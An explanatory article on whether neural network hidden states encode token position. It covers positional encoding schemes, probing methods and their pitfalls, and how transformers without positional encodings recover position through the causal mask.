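# Do neural networks encode sequence position? Testing hidden states with probes, and what t-SNE plots can and cannot show

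## What does it mean for a hidden state to encode position?

A neural network that reads text splits it into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token at each stage of processing. Researchers call these vectors hidden states because they lie between the input and the output. A hidden state can carry information about which word the token is, its grammar or the topic of the text. It may also carry the token's position, or place in the sequence. Word order affects meaning, so a language model needs some access to position. Yet the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses an operation that ignores order unless its designers add something to it.

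The claim that hidden states "encode position" may mean that a statistical tool can recover position from the vector, that position is visible in a plot of the vectors, or that the network uses position. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gave each token a starting vector of 512 numbers from a lookup table that the network learns in training. If each word in "dog bites man" is one token, "bites" gets the same 512 numbers from the table wherever it stands in the sentence.

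The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the part of the original model that processes the input. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. The layer adds each step's output to that step's input, so the hidden state of "bites" after the third layer is roughly its starting vector plus what the three layers added.

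Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values under those weights. The original model ran eight of these computations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. They are known as attention heads.

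Models that generate text also use a causal mask. They learn by predicting each next token, and if the vector for "bites" could draw on "man", the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In "dog bites man", "dog" then attends only to itself, "bites" attends to "dog" and itself, and "man" attends to all three.

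### Attention without order

The score formula uses only the contents of two vectors, not the positions of their tokens. For example, suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "bites" is (0, 1) and "man" is (1, 1), and the queries, keys and values equal these vectors. With no mask and no division by $\sqrt{d}$, "bites" in "dog bites man" has a score of 0 with "dog", 1 with itself and 1 with "man". Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, which give "bites" an output of about (0.58, 0.84). For "man bites dog", the calculation adds the same three terms in a different order, so the output for "bites" is the same.

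In general, if $X$ is the matrix with one row per token and $P$ is any reordering of the rows, then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

Shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. The feed-forward network cannot change this, because it processes each token separately. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to the whole stack by induction, because when a layer's input is shuffled, its output is shuffled in the same way.

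A sentence thus becomes an unordered collection. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, calls this a multiset, a set that may contain the same item more than once. "The dog chased the cat" keeps both copies of "the" (ignoring the capital letter), but the two have identical hidden states at every layer, so no tool could determine from the vectors which came first. According to Lin and Barcelo (2025) in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, if such a network accepts a string of symbols, it must accept every reordering of that string.

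A probe given only the word can still guess its position better than chance, because some words favour certain places, as "Dear" does in a letter. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* acknowledges that word statistics can carry this signal, but points out that the network cannot turn it into outputs that depend on order.

The causal mask breaks the symmetry. In the toy calculation with the mask on, "bites" combines only "dog" and itself in "dog bites man", which gives (0.27, 0.73), and only "man" and itself in "man bites dog", which gives (0.5, 1.0). *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved in general that masked attention lacks the shuffling property. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that an unmasked model such as BERT collapses into a "bag of words" without a position signal, while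 a model with a causal mask can still treat its input as a sequence. The mask alone provides a direction, from earlier tokens to later ones, but does not directly provide the distance between them.

### How designers supply position

Most transformers receive a positional encoding, a signal that tells them where tokens are. The oldest design is **absolute encoding**, which adds to each token's starting vector a second vector $p_i$ that depends only on the index $i$. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned a table of such vectors, one per index, and a table of this kind has no entry for indices beyond its end. Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs from sines and cosines:

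$$p_{i,2k} = \sin\!\left(i/10000^{2k/d_{\text{model}}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2k+1} = \cos\!\left(i/10000^{2k/d_{\text{model}}}\right)$$

Here $k$ numbers the pairs of entries and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the vector. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) compares the pairs to clock hands that turn at different speeds. The fast hands separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones separate distant stretches of text. Vaswani and colleagues also tried a learned table and got nearly identical translation results. With either version, the hidden state contains the index before the first layer runs, so finding it there is expected. The open question is how much of it later layers keep.

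**Relative encoding** leaves the starting vectors unchanged and adjusts the attention scores according to the offset $i-j$ between two tokens. The language model T5 adds a learned number to the score for each range of distances. ALiBi, which the model BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

Rotary position embedding, or **RoPE**, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, reaches a relative result by an absolute route. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the query at position $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$, with a different $\theta$ for each pair. If $R(\phi)$ is the matrix that rotates by $\phi$, the dot product of the turned vectors is

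$$(R(m\theta)\,q)\cdot(R(n\theta)\,k) = q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k.$$

If both tokens move 100 places along, both angles grow by $100\theta$, so the difference between them stays the same. A single rotated query does depend on its index, as Li stresses, and the index cancels only in the dot product with a key. RoPE rotates the queries and keys, which set the attention weights, but usually not the values, which attention adds to the hidden state. It therefore doesn't write an index into the hidden state directly. If a tool finds one there, the network has built it through the attention weights and the mask.

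Some transformers have no positional encoding, a design called **NoPE**, and depend on the mask or on other kinds of layer for information about order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls relative encodings the industry standard, and Li's survey of disclosed designs, current to August 2026, finds that open text-generating models have mostly converged on RoPE since 2022. But some large hybrid models now use NoPE. These models alternate layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend to a short window or update a running memory. Kimi K3, for example, uses NoPE in its whole-text layers.

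Recurrent networks don't need a separate positional encoding. They read one token at a time and compute each hidden state from the current token and the previous hidden state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, so reading "dog" and then "bites" generally leaves a different state from reading "bites" and then "dog". But the state may still not encode position. If training produced an $f$ that discarded $h_{t-1}$, the state would reflect only the current token and carry no information about $t$. Whether a recurrent state encodes position therefore has to be tested, as it does for a transformer.

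### Position of what, counted from where?

Suppose a model splits a shopping note into the tokens "Buy", "apples", ",", "straw", "berries", "and", "milk". "berries" has several positions. Its index from the start is 5, and its offset from "apples" is 3. It belongs to the second item of a list, and it is the second token of its word. If the note is on its own line, "berries" is also the fifth token in that line.

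If we add a three-token greeting on the line above and count the line break as a fourth token, the index rises to 9 and every other count stays the same. A researcher who tests only notes without greetings cannot separate the index from the place in the line, so a tool that seems to measure one may be measuring the other. From here on, "position" alone means the index from the start.

Whether a model's hidden states encode position can depend on whether position means a token's index or its offset from another token. Dawes and colleagues report that Puvvada and colleagues had earlier been able to predict the index from hidden states when every layer was a whole-text NoPE layer, but not when the model was a hybrid. In their own measurements on hybrids, Dawes and colleagues found that the hidden states of nearby tokens resemble each other more than those of distant tokens, so they carry information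 about offset even where the index is missing.

### Decodable, visible, used

The standard tool for recovering a property from hidden states is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property while the network stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. If a probe predicts position well on texts outside its training set, position is *decodable*. The usual score for a numerical target is R², the share of the variance in position that the probe explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

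Position is *visible* when the points in a plot of the vectors are arranged by position. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a plot needs a method that reduces them to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. The nonlinear method t-SNE places points so that near neighbours tend to stay near. With either method, a property stands out when it accounts for much of the difference between vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures that share by using regression to predict the vectors from the property. The resulting R² can differ from a probe's R², which measures how well the vectors predict the property.

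Finally, the model *uses* the position in its hidden states if changing that information changes what the model does.

Position can be perfectly decodable from a hidden state without being visible in a plot or used by the network. In an invented example, a network's hidden states have 512 entries. The first 511 reflect the content of the text, and each has a variance of 1. The last entry holds the token's index, scaled so that positions 1 to 1,000 run from 0 to 0.35, and no later layer uses it. A linear probe can recover position with an R² of 1 by rescaling the last entry. But that entry supplies only about 0.002% of the total variance. The squared distance between two tokens with unrelated content averages about 1,022, and position contributes at most 0.12 of that, so PCA and t-SNE will both arrange the points by content. Setting the last entry to zero would leave every prediction unchanged.

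Trained networks show a milder form of the same gap between what a probe can recover and what the network needs for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They scored almost the same on networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only 60% to 63% in a companion experiment where networks started from random word vectors. A probe could likewise recover position from a network that does not need it for its task.

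A network can also use a feature that is hard to see in a plot of its hidden states. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on every test case. The simple feature explained over half of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the complicated one explained about 5%. A PCA plot showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no clear trace of the complicated one, although the network depended equally on both for its answers. A plot with no sign of position is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use position.

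Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Some researchers call a state a "representation" only if the system uses the information, while in machine learning it is often enough that the state carries it. Much of the disagreement over whether a network "represents" position is about what the word means.

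It is harder to tell whether a model uses position information in its hidden states when it also has a relative encoding. A transformer with RoPE or ALiBi responds to the offsets between tokens through its attention scores, whatever its hidden states contain. Shuffling the input words usually changes its predictions, which shows that the model is sensitive to order but not whether it uses any position information stored in the hidden states. To test that, a researcher has to remove or overwrite the part of the hidden states that carries position (an ablation), leave the encoding in the attention scores unchanged, and see whether the predictions change.

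## How do you test for position with a probe, and what can go wrong?

Position is unusually easy to probe for because the labels come from counting tokens, whereas probing for grammar requires people to label the texts. Interpreting the score is harder, because a probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with how the network encodes position.

### From texts to a score

The researcher collects a large set of texts, cuts them to the same length so that every position is equally common, and splits them into training, validation and test sets. The researcher then runs all the texts through the frozen network and saves each token's hidden state at each layer, along with the token's index. Next, the researcher fits a separate probe for each layer using only the training texts, chooses settings such as the probe's size on the validation texts, and computes the final score on the test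 texts.

The simplest probe is a linear regression. From a hidden state $h$ it predicts the position

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

and fitting it means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over the training tokens, where $y_i$ is the true position of token $i$. The second term discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise.

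A classifier instead treats every position as a separate category. The linear version computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $A$ has one row per position, and picks the most probable position. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, the regression has 769 adjustable numbers and a linear classifier for 1,024 positions has 787,456. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) used a small two-layer neural network instead of a linear classifier to choose among 1,024 positions. They trained one probe per layer, for 10,000 steps of 64,000 tokens each.

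Three metrics are common: accuracy (the share of exactly correct predictions), mean absolute distance (how many tokens the prediction is off by, on average) and R². Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use a version of R² for unseen data,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{probe}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the test data and the comparison in the denominator always predicts the mean of the training data. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

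Always guessing the middle of 1,024 equally likely positions gives errors spread evenly between 0 and 512, so the mean absolute error is 256. Random guessing is worse, because two independent random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart. The exact formula for $N$ positions, $(N^2-1)/3N$, gives a mean error of 341. For sequences of 512 tokens, always guessing the middle gives a mean error of 128, which *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) plots as a baseline beside its probe results.

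The metrics can disagree badly, as these invented probes show:

| Predictions, for 1,024 positions | Accuracy | Mean absolute distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | 0.1% | 256 | 0 |
| Random | 0.1% | 341 | −1 |
| Always off by one | 0% | 1 | 0.99999 |
| Right half the time, otherwise random | 50% | 171 | 0 |

Accuracy counts a near miss the same as any other error, and R² weights large errors heavily. Errors can also be large even when R² is high. If positions 1 to 1,024 are equally common, their standard deviation is about 296, so an R² of 0.9 still leaves a typical error (root mean square) of about 93 tokens, and 0.99 leaves about 30. If the texts differ in length, early positions are more common than late ones, and the baselines have to be recomputed. The constant guess with the lowest mean absolute distance is then the median position in the training texts.

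### Fitting noise

Suppose the researcher has only 500 independent hidden states of 768 entries each. A perfect linear fit has to satisfy 500 equations, one per state, with 768 free weights. If $H$ is the matrix with one state per row and the rows are linearly independent, then

$$w = H^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}y$$

satisfies them all, whatever the labels $y$ are. The probe would reach an R² of 1 on its training data even if someone had drawn the positions from a hat.

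Testing a probe on unseen data can show whether it has only memorized its training labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random yes-or-no labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three models that handle both images and text. On held-out states, the probes averaged about 48% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for a real difference in the input peaked at 99% or more.

A similar check is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe with the same settings and test it on true labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applied this check to the R² of a linear probe. For regressions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores a probe as one minus the ratio of its error to the shuffled control's error. A position probe that is off by 64 tokens would score 0.75 if its control were off by 256.

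When the target is position, the control has to shuffle labels among the tokens within each text. If every text runs from position 1 to 1,024, they all have the same sequence of position labels, so exchanging whole sequences between texts changes nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did exchange whole sequences, which suited its targets, such as the state of a string of nested brackets. Its control probes fell to what position alone could predict, about 24% on the bracket task, where the real probes reached 100%.

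### Neighbours in the test set

A thousand texts of 1,024 tokens supply about a million hidden states. If you pick test tokens from them at random, almost every one will have close neighbours in the training set, from the same passage and with nearly the same index. A flexible probe can then learn that states about penguins belong near position 400, because one training text mentioned penguins there. That rule would work on the penguin tokens in the test set, which come from the same text, but fail on a new text.

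The effect of this kind of leak varies a lot. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used linear probes to predict a quantity that changes slowly along artificial sequences. The median R² was barely lower with entirely new sequences (0.976) than with randomly chosen test tokens (0.986). But for one type of sequence, R² declined steadily under both stricter splits, and this decline didn't show up under the random split.

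More flexible probes can gain much more from a leak. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a neural-network probe on a Llama model was used to detect false answers to questions about scientists. It scored 0.765 when the test questions were about new people and 0.904 when the same people appeared in training. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A leak can also lower the score. In the data described in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example had a near-copy with the opposite label. Accuracy was 24% when a random split separated the pairs between the training and test sets, compared with 56% when the pairs stayed together.

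How the data is split can even reverse the ranking of layers. Feghhi and colleagues used hidden states of GPT2-XL to predict the brain activity of people reading short passages. When they shuffled sentences between training and test sets, the early and late layers did best and the middle ones worst, but when they held out whole passages, the middle layers did best. Across layers, the scores from the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Under the shuffled split, GPT2-XL did worse than features that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. Any test of which layer encodes position most strongly should therefore split the data by text, with all texts from the same document on the same side.

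### When the words give the position away

Splitting by text does not help if the test texts resemble the training texts. News reports open with a place and a date, letters with a greeting, and scientific papers with an abstract. A probe that detects openings will predict low positions well in any text of the same kind, even if the network does not encode position.

One remedy is to start each text at a random point in its document, so that the first token the network reads is rarely the first token of the document. Another is to measure how well the words alone predict position. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained its control probe only on counts of short character strings from the text. The equivalent for position is a probe that receives only the token and its neighbours.

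Randomising the input goes further. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) probed for place in a list of 20 statements of the form "the [object] is in Box [letter]", where guessing would be right 5% of the time. The objects were in random order, and training and testing used separate prompts. The letters must also be in random order, because the probe reads the hidden state at the letter and could otherwise infer the position from the letter itself. Chi and colleagues removed content altogether by feeding the network random vectors instead of words. But a trained network was not trained on input like this, so it may still track position in ordinary text even if a probe fails on random input. A researcher can therefore test on both natural text and the same tokens in shuffled order.

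### Untrained networks and random labels

Many studies compare a trained network with an untrained copy whose weights are random. For most properties, this shows how much the probe can extract without the network learning anything. The baseline is harder to interpret for position, because the architecture alone can encode it. Chi and colleagues found that a probe could recover position from an untrained transformer with a causal mask and no positional encoding. Feghhi and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-XL encodes a sentence's position in its passage, because the model adds the same random position vectors to every text. The comparison therefore measures what training adds to the position signal. If the two networks score equally, position may be present in both.

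Random labels give a different kind of baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads a property from the hidden states or learns the task itself. Their main test was part of speech. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising a tag for each. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

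| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on word identity.

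For position, the researcher can assign each word a random number from 1 to 1,024 and train the same probe to predict that number. A good score means the probe can memorise a number for each word, so some of its success on real positions may come from learning, for example, that "Dear" goes with position 1. Testing the probe on new texts doesn't prevent this, because they reuse the same words.

Assigning the random numbers to positions is less useful. If position 1 becomes 517 and position 2 becomes 88, a linear classifier with one category per position will be exactly as accurate as before, because its category names are arbitrary. A linear regression will usually fail, so with regression this version tests whether the position code runs in order along a line.

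Selectivity remains a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the reasoning behind control tasks after its own probe scored 74% on random tags. That score made the probe look like the least selective of the probes, although other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that the hidden states cannot contain the random labels, but those labels depend only on the words, which the hidden states do contain.

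### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are 1,024 equally likely positions and she makes no use of the states, each label takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If a probe narrows every token down to 16 equally likely positions, each label takes only 4 bits. But Alice also needs bits to convey the probe, so a complicated probe that memorises its answers saves little.

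In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the first block of $n_1$ labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total for $K$ categories is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)},$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ blocks and $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the true label $y_i$ of the hidden state $h_i$. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. For position, each block should consist of whole texts, or neighbouring tokens will leak from one block to the next.

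On ELMo's input layer, Voita and Titov's standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so ranking them by accuracy put them in the wrong order. The code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, the ranking by accuracy was wrong in eight and the ranking by code length in none. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In a second experiment on part of speech, accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for one with random weights above the input layer, while the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

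### Linear or more powerful probes?

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. One argument for linear probes is that they are less able to learn the task on their own, as Hewitt and Liang's table suggests. Another is that the rest of the network can easily use a linearly encoded property, because attention and the feed-forward network both start by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. The next layer can therefore read position if it is encoded linearly, though it may not use it.

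Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that the hidden state $R$ supplies about the property $T$. Any probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy in bits. For 1,024 equally likely positions, $H(T)$ is 10 bits, so the probe's cross-entropy of 4 bits per token means that the state carries at least 6 bits of information about position. A better probe can only tighten this bound, and on this view there is no difference between a probe reading a property from the state and learning the task itself.

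Pimentel and colleagues show that hidden states hold as much information about a property as the original sentence does, provided that no two tokens in any contexts share the same vector. Under that assumption, a perfect probe could always recover position, so there would be no point in asking whether the information is present. The assumption fails in one important case, the unmasked transformer without positional encoding, where two copies of "the" have identical hidden states. For most other networks, the useful question is how easily a probe can extract position, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

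The two camps are partly answering different questions. A powerful probe tested on new texts is better for showing that position is recoverable at all, as long as a words-only baseline accompanies it. Showing that position has a simple form requires a simple probe. Running both takes little extra work, and the more powerful probe doesn't always score higher. In *Refit the Probe*, a neural-network probe beat the linear one by less than one point on one transformer (96.9% and 96.1%) and did worse on another (52.5% and 56.0%). Because the choice of probe affects what a result shows, Haviv and colleagues' distances, which come from a two-layer classifier, are not comparable with R² values from linear regressions.

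### What a failed probe leaves open

A poor score on a position probe can have several explanations, though Belinkov notes that researchers often take a poor score to mean that the property is absent or unusable. If a network placed 1,024 positions evenly around a circle, a linear classifier could identify every position exactly, but a linear regression would reach an R² of only $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, because no straight direction puts all the points in order. Some recurrent networks store order in a form that linear probes cannot decode at all. The researcher may also have used too few texts, probed the wrong layer or tested for the wrong count, since a network can track a token's place in its sentence and discard its index from the start of the text.

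Bugs can also make a probe fail. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe on a Mistral model that did little better than chance because the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Fixing this changed both the score and the choice of layer. One safeguard is to add a weak artificial position signal to the saved hidden states and check that the probe finds it. If it doesn't, its failure on the original states is little evidence that they lack position information.

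### Nanda's word-index probe

A small experiment on GPT-2 Small shows many of these problems together. GPT-2 splits longer words into several tokens, so the third word of a sentence may end at the third token or the eighth. The model receives the token index by design. In a few hours' work with Wes Gurnee, written up informally in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda tested whether the model also tracks the word index.

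Nanda gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. The probe, a linear classifier, predicted each word's position among the seven from the hidden state after layer 3 at the word's last token. The training and test words came from different parts of the dictionary, so memorising words could not help. Nanda did not record the accuracy, but a chart of the guesses shows that the probe worked well for the early words and less well for the later ones.

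A probe could predict the word index from the token index, which grows with every word. If word lengths of one, two and three tokens are equally likely, the token index alone explains 86% of the variance in the word index, and the best possible guess from it would be right about 55% of the time. That is the baseline for this experiment, well above the 14% that comes from guessing at random among seven words. Guesses based on the token index would also be less accurate for later words, because uncertainty about length accumulates from word to word.

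Nanda's best evidence is that, among tokens with the same token index, the probe's guesses still lean towards the correct word index. The token index cannot explain this, but a space at the start of the token might. In GPT-2, the first token of a word usually begins with a space, so if a word's last token begins with a space, the word is a single token long. At a fixed token index, a short last word makes it more likely that more words have gone by. Nanda lists this problem, along with the lack of any test of whether the model uses the word index.

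*Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, a student project by Baldwin and Newkirk, repeated the experiment with ten words and got about 75% accuracy. The probe identified 99.6% of the first words but only 41% of the ninth. Baldwin and Newkirk drew their words from the 10,000 most common in English. The more of these GPT-2 keeps as single tokens, the better the token index predicts the word index. If all of them were single tokens, the token index would always determine the word index.

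Baldwin and Newkirk also tried real sentences, grouping word positions into ten bins. On one collection of texts, the probe reached 63% on the trained model and about 10% on an untrained GPT-2. The second result is surprisingly low, because an untrained GPT-2 still adds a different vector at each token index, and token index is correlated with word position in these texts too. They did not tune the probe's settings, which may have suited the trained model better.

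Better designs would hold the token index fixed. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe that receives a baseline feature and the hidden state with one that receives the baseline feature and zeros in place of the state. If the baseline feature is the token index, the difference between their scores measures what the hidden state adds. A second option is to shuffle the word labels only among tokens that share an index, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did for a different property that varied with position. For follow-up work, Nanda suggests comparing an input made of a three-token word and a one-token word with an input made of words of one, two and one tokens. Both inputs end with a one-token word at the fourth token, but that word is the second in one input and the third in the other. A probe that can tell them apart is using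 neither the token index nor the space.

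## How can a transformer know position when it is never told?

GPT-2 is given the index of every token, but probes can also find position in the hidden states of a transformer with no positional encoding (NoPE). In 2019, Irie and colleagues reported that language models for speech recognition did better without positional encoding than with sinusoidal encodings. Haviv and colleagues showed that models of ordinary text also work without positional encoding, then used probes to test whether the models' hidden states encoded position.

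### Nearly as good without an encoding

Haviv and colleagues trained GPT-style models of four sizes on about 21 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 24 layers, and read 1,024 tokens at a time. At each size, they compared a NoPE model with models that encoded position with a learned table, sines and cosines, or ALiBi. They repeated the comparison on Wikipedia articles and with a masked language model, which fills in hidden words and has no causal mask.

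The table gives language-model perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Encoding | Pile, 125 million parameters | Pile, 1.3 billion | Wikipedia, 247 million | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 | 20.97 | 147.18 |
| Learned table | 22.04 | 13.05 | 20.42 | 4.06 |
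| Sines and cosines | 21.49 | 12.93 | 20.16 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 19.71 | 4.00 |

The NoPE models came last in every column, but among the models with a causal mask the margin was small. At 1.3 billion parameters, the learned table improved perplexity over NoPE by only 0.05. On Wikipedia it helped by 0.55, but Haviv and colleagues cite earlier runs of a similar model whose perplexities differed by up to 0.9 between random seeds. ALiBi had a clearer advantage, which grew with input length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. Le Scao and colleagues found a similar ranking on 27 other tasks, where a NoPE model averaged 41.2% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for a learned table and 43.7% for ALiBi.

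The masked model could not learn without an encoding, as the symmetry argument predicts for a model that also lacks a causal mask. Its perplexity was 147.18, compared with 4.06 with the learned table. Masked models generally have lower perplexity than the others because they use the words on both sides of the gap.

Haviv and colleagues then trained their two-layer probes on each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. After the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than random guessing. Within four layers it could recover position, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as it was on the model with a learned table. Position became harder to recover in the final layers of all the models. The probe was more precise near the start of a sequence than further along.

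The NoPE model's hidden states seemed to contain more position information than the ALiBi model's, but the ALiBi model predicted text better, so a more accurate position probe does not indicate a better language model. ALiBi supplies the offsets between tokens directly in the attention scores, which may make it less necessary for the hidden states to encode each token's index.

### What shuffling the words can show

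To test whether position matters to a NoPE model, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token and measured how well the model predicted that token. They ran the Wikipedia model on 100 inputs, with sequences of 512 tokens. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. If the loss is in bits, which would fit the model's perplexity of 20.97 (4.4 bits), a loss of 11 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,000.

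Haviv and colleagues concluded that the model uses the position information it acquires. The test shows that the model depends heavily on word order, but not that it uses the index the probe found. A program that predicts each word only from the word before it would also do badly on this test, even though it doesn't keep track of position, because shuffling 250 words leaves the word it needs in last place only once in 250 times.

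A network can encode a token's index while its prediction ignores the order of the tokens before it. In a single-layer NoPE transformer, the causal mask hides nothing from the last token, so "man" gets the same output in "dog bites man" and "bites dog man", even if the layer has computed that "man" is the third token. The order of the earlier tokens can affect the prediction only from the second layer on, where the hidden states of "dog" and "bites" already depend on what came before them.

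Shuffled text is also unlike anything the model saw in training, which may account for part of the rise in loss. A more direct test would change the index while leaving the nearby words in order.

### Counting by averaging

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens each position can attend to. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer is enough to recover position, by constructing weights that do so.

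Their construction starts with a mark on the first token, usually a special start-of-text token. One entry of its vector is 1, and the same entry is 0 for every other token. The key matrix gives every token the same key, so all the scores for a given query are equal. Softmax then gives each of the $t$ tokens visible at position $t$ a weight of $1/t$. The value matrix copies the mark, so the head's output is

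$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

A wide enough feed-forward network can turn $1/t$ into $t$. Without the mask, every token would attend to all $L$ tokens and the output would be $1/L$ at every position, which gives the length of the text but not any token's position.

| Position $t$ | Output $1/t$ | Gap to the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
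| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| 101 | 0.0099 | 0.000097 |

The outputs at neighbouring positions $t$ and $t+1$ differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, or roughly $1/t^2$. An error of 0.0001 in the output therefore shifts the estimated position by about $0.0001\,t^2$ tokens, which is 0.01 tokens at position 10, one token at position 100 and 100 tokens at position 1,000. This fits what Haviv and colleagues saw, since their probe's predictions grew blurrier along the sequence, although any signal that flattens out along the sequence would produce some blur.

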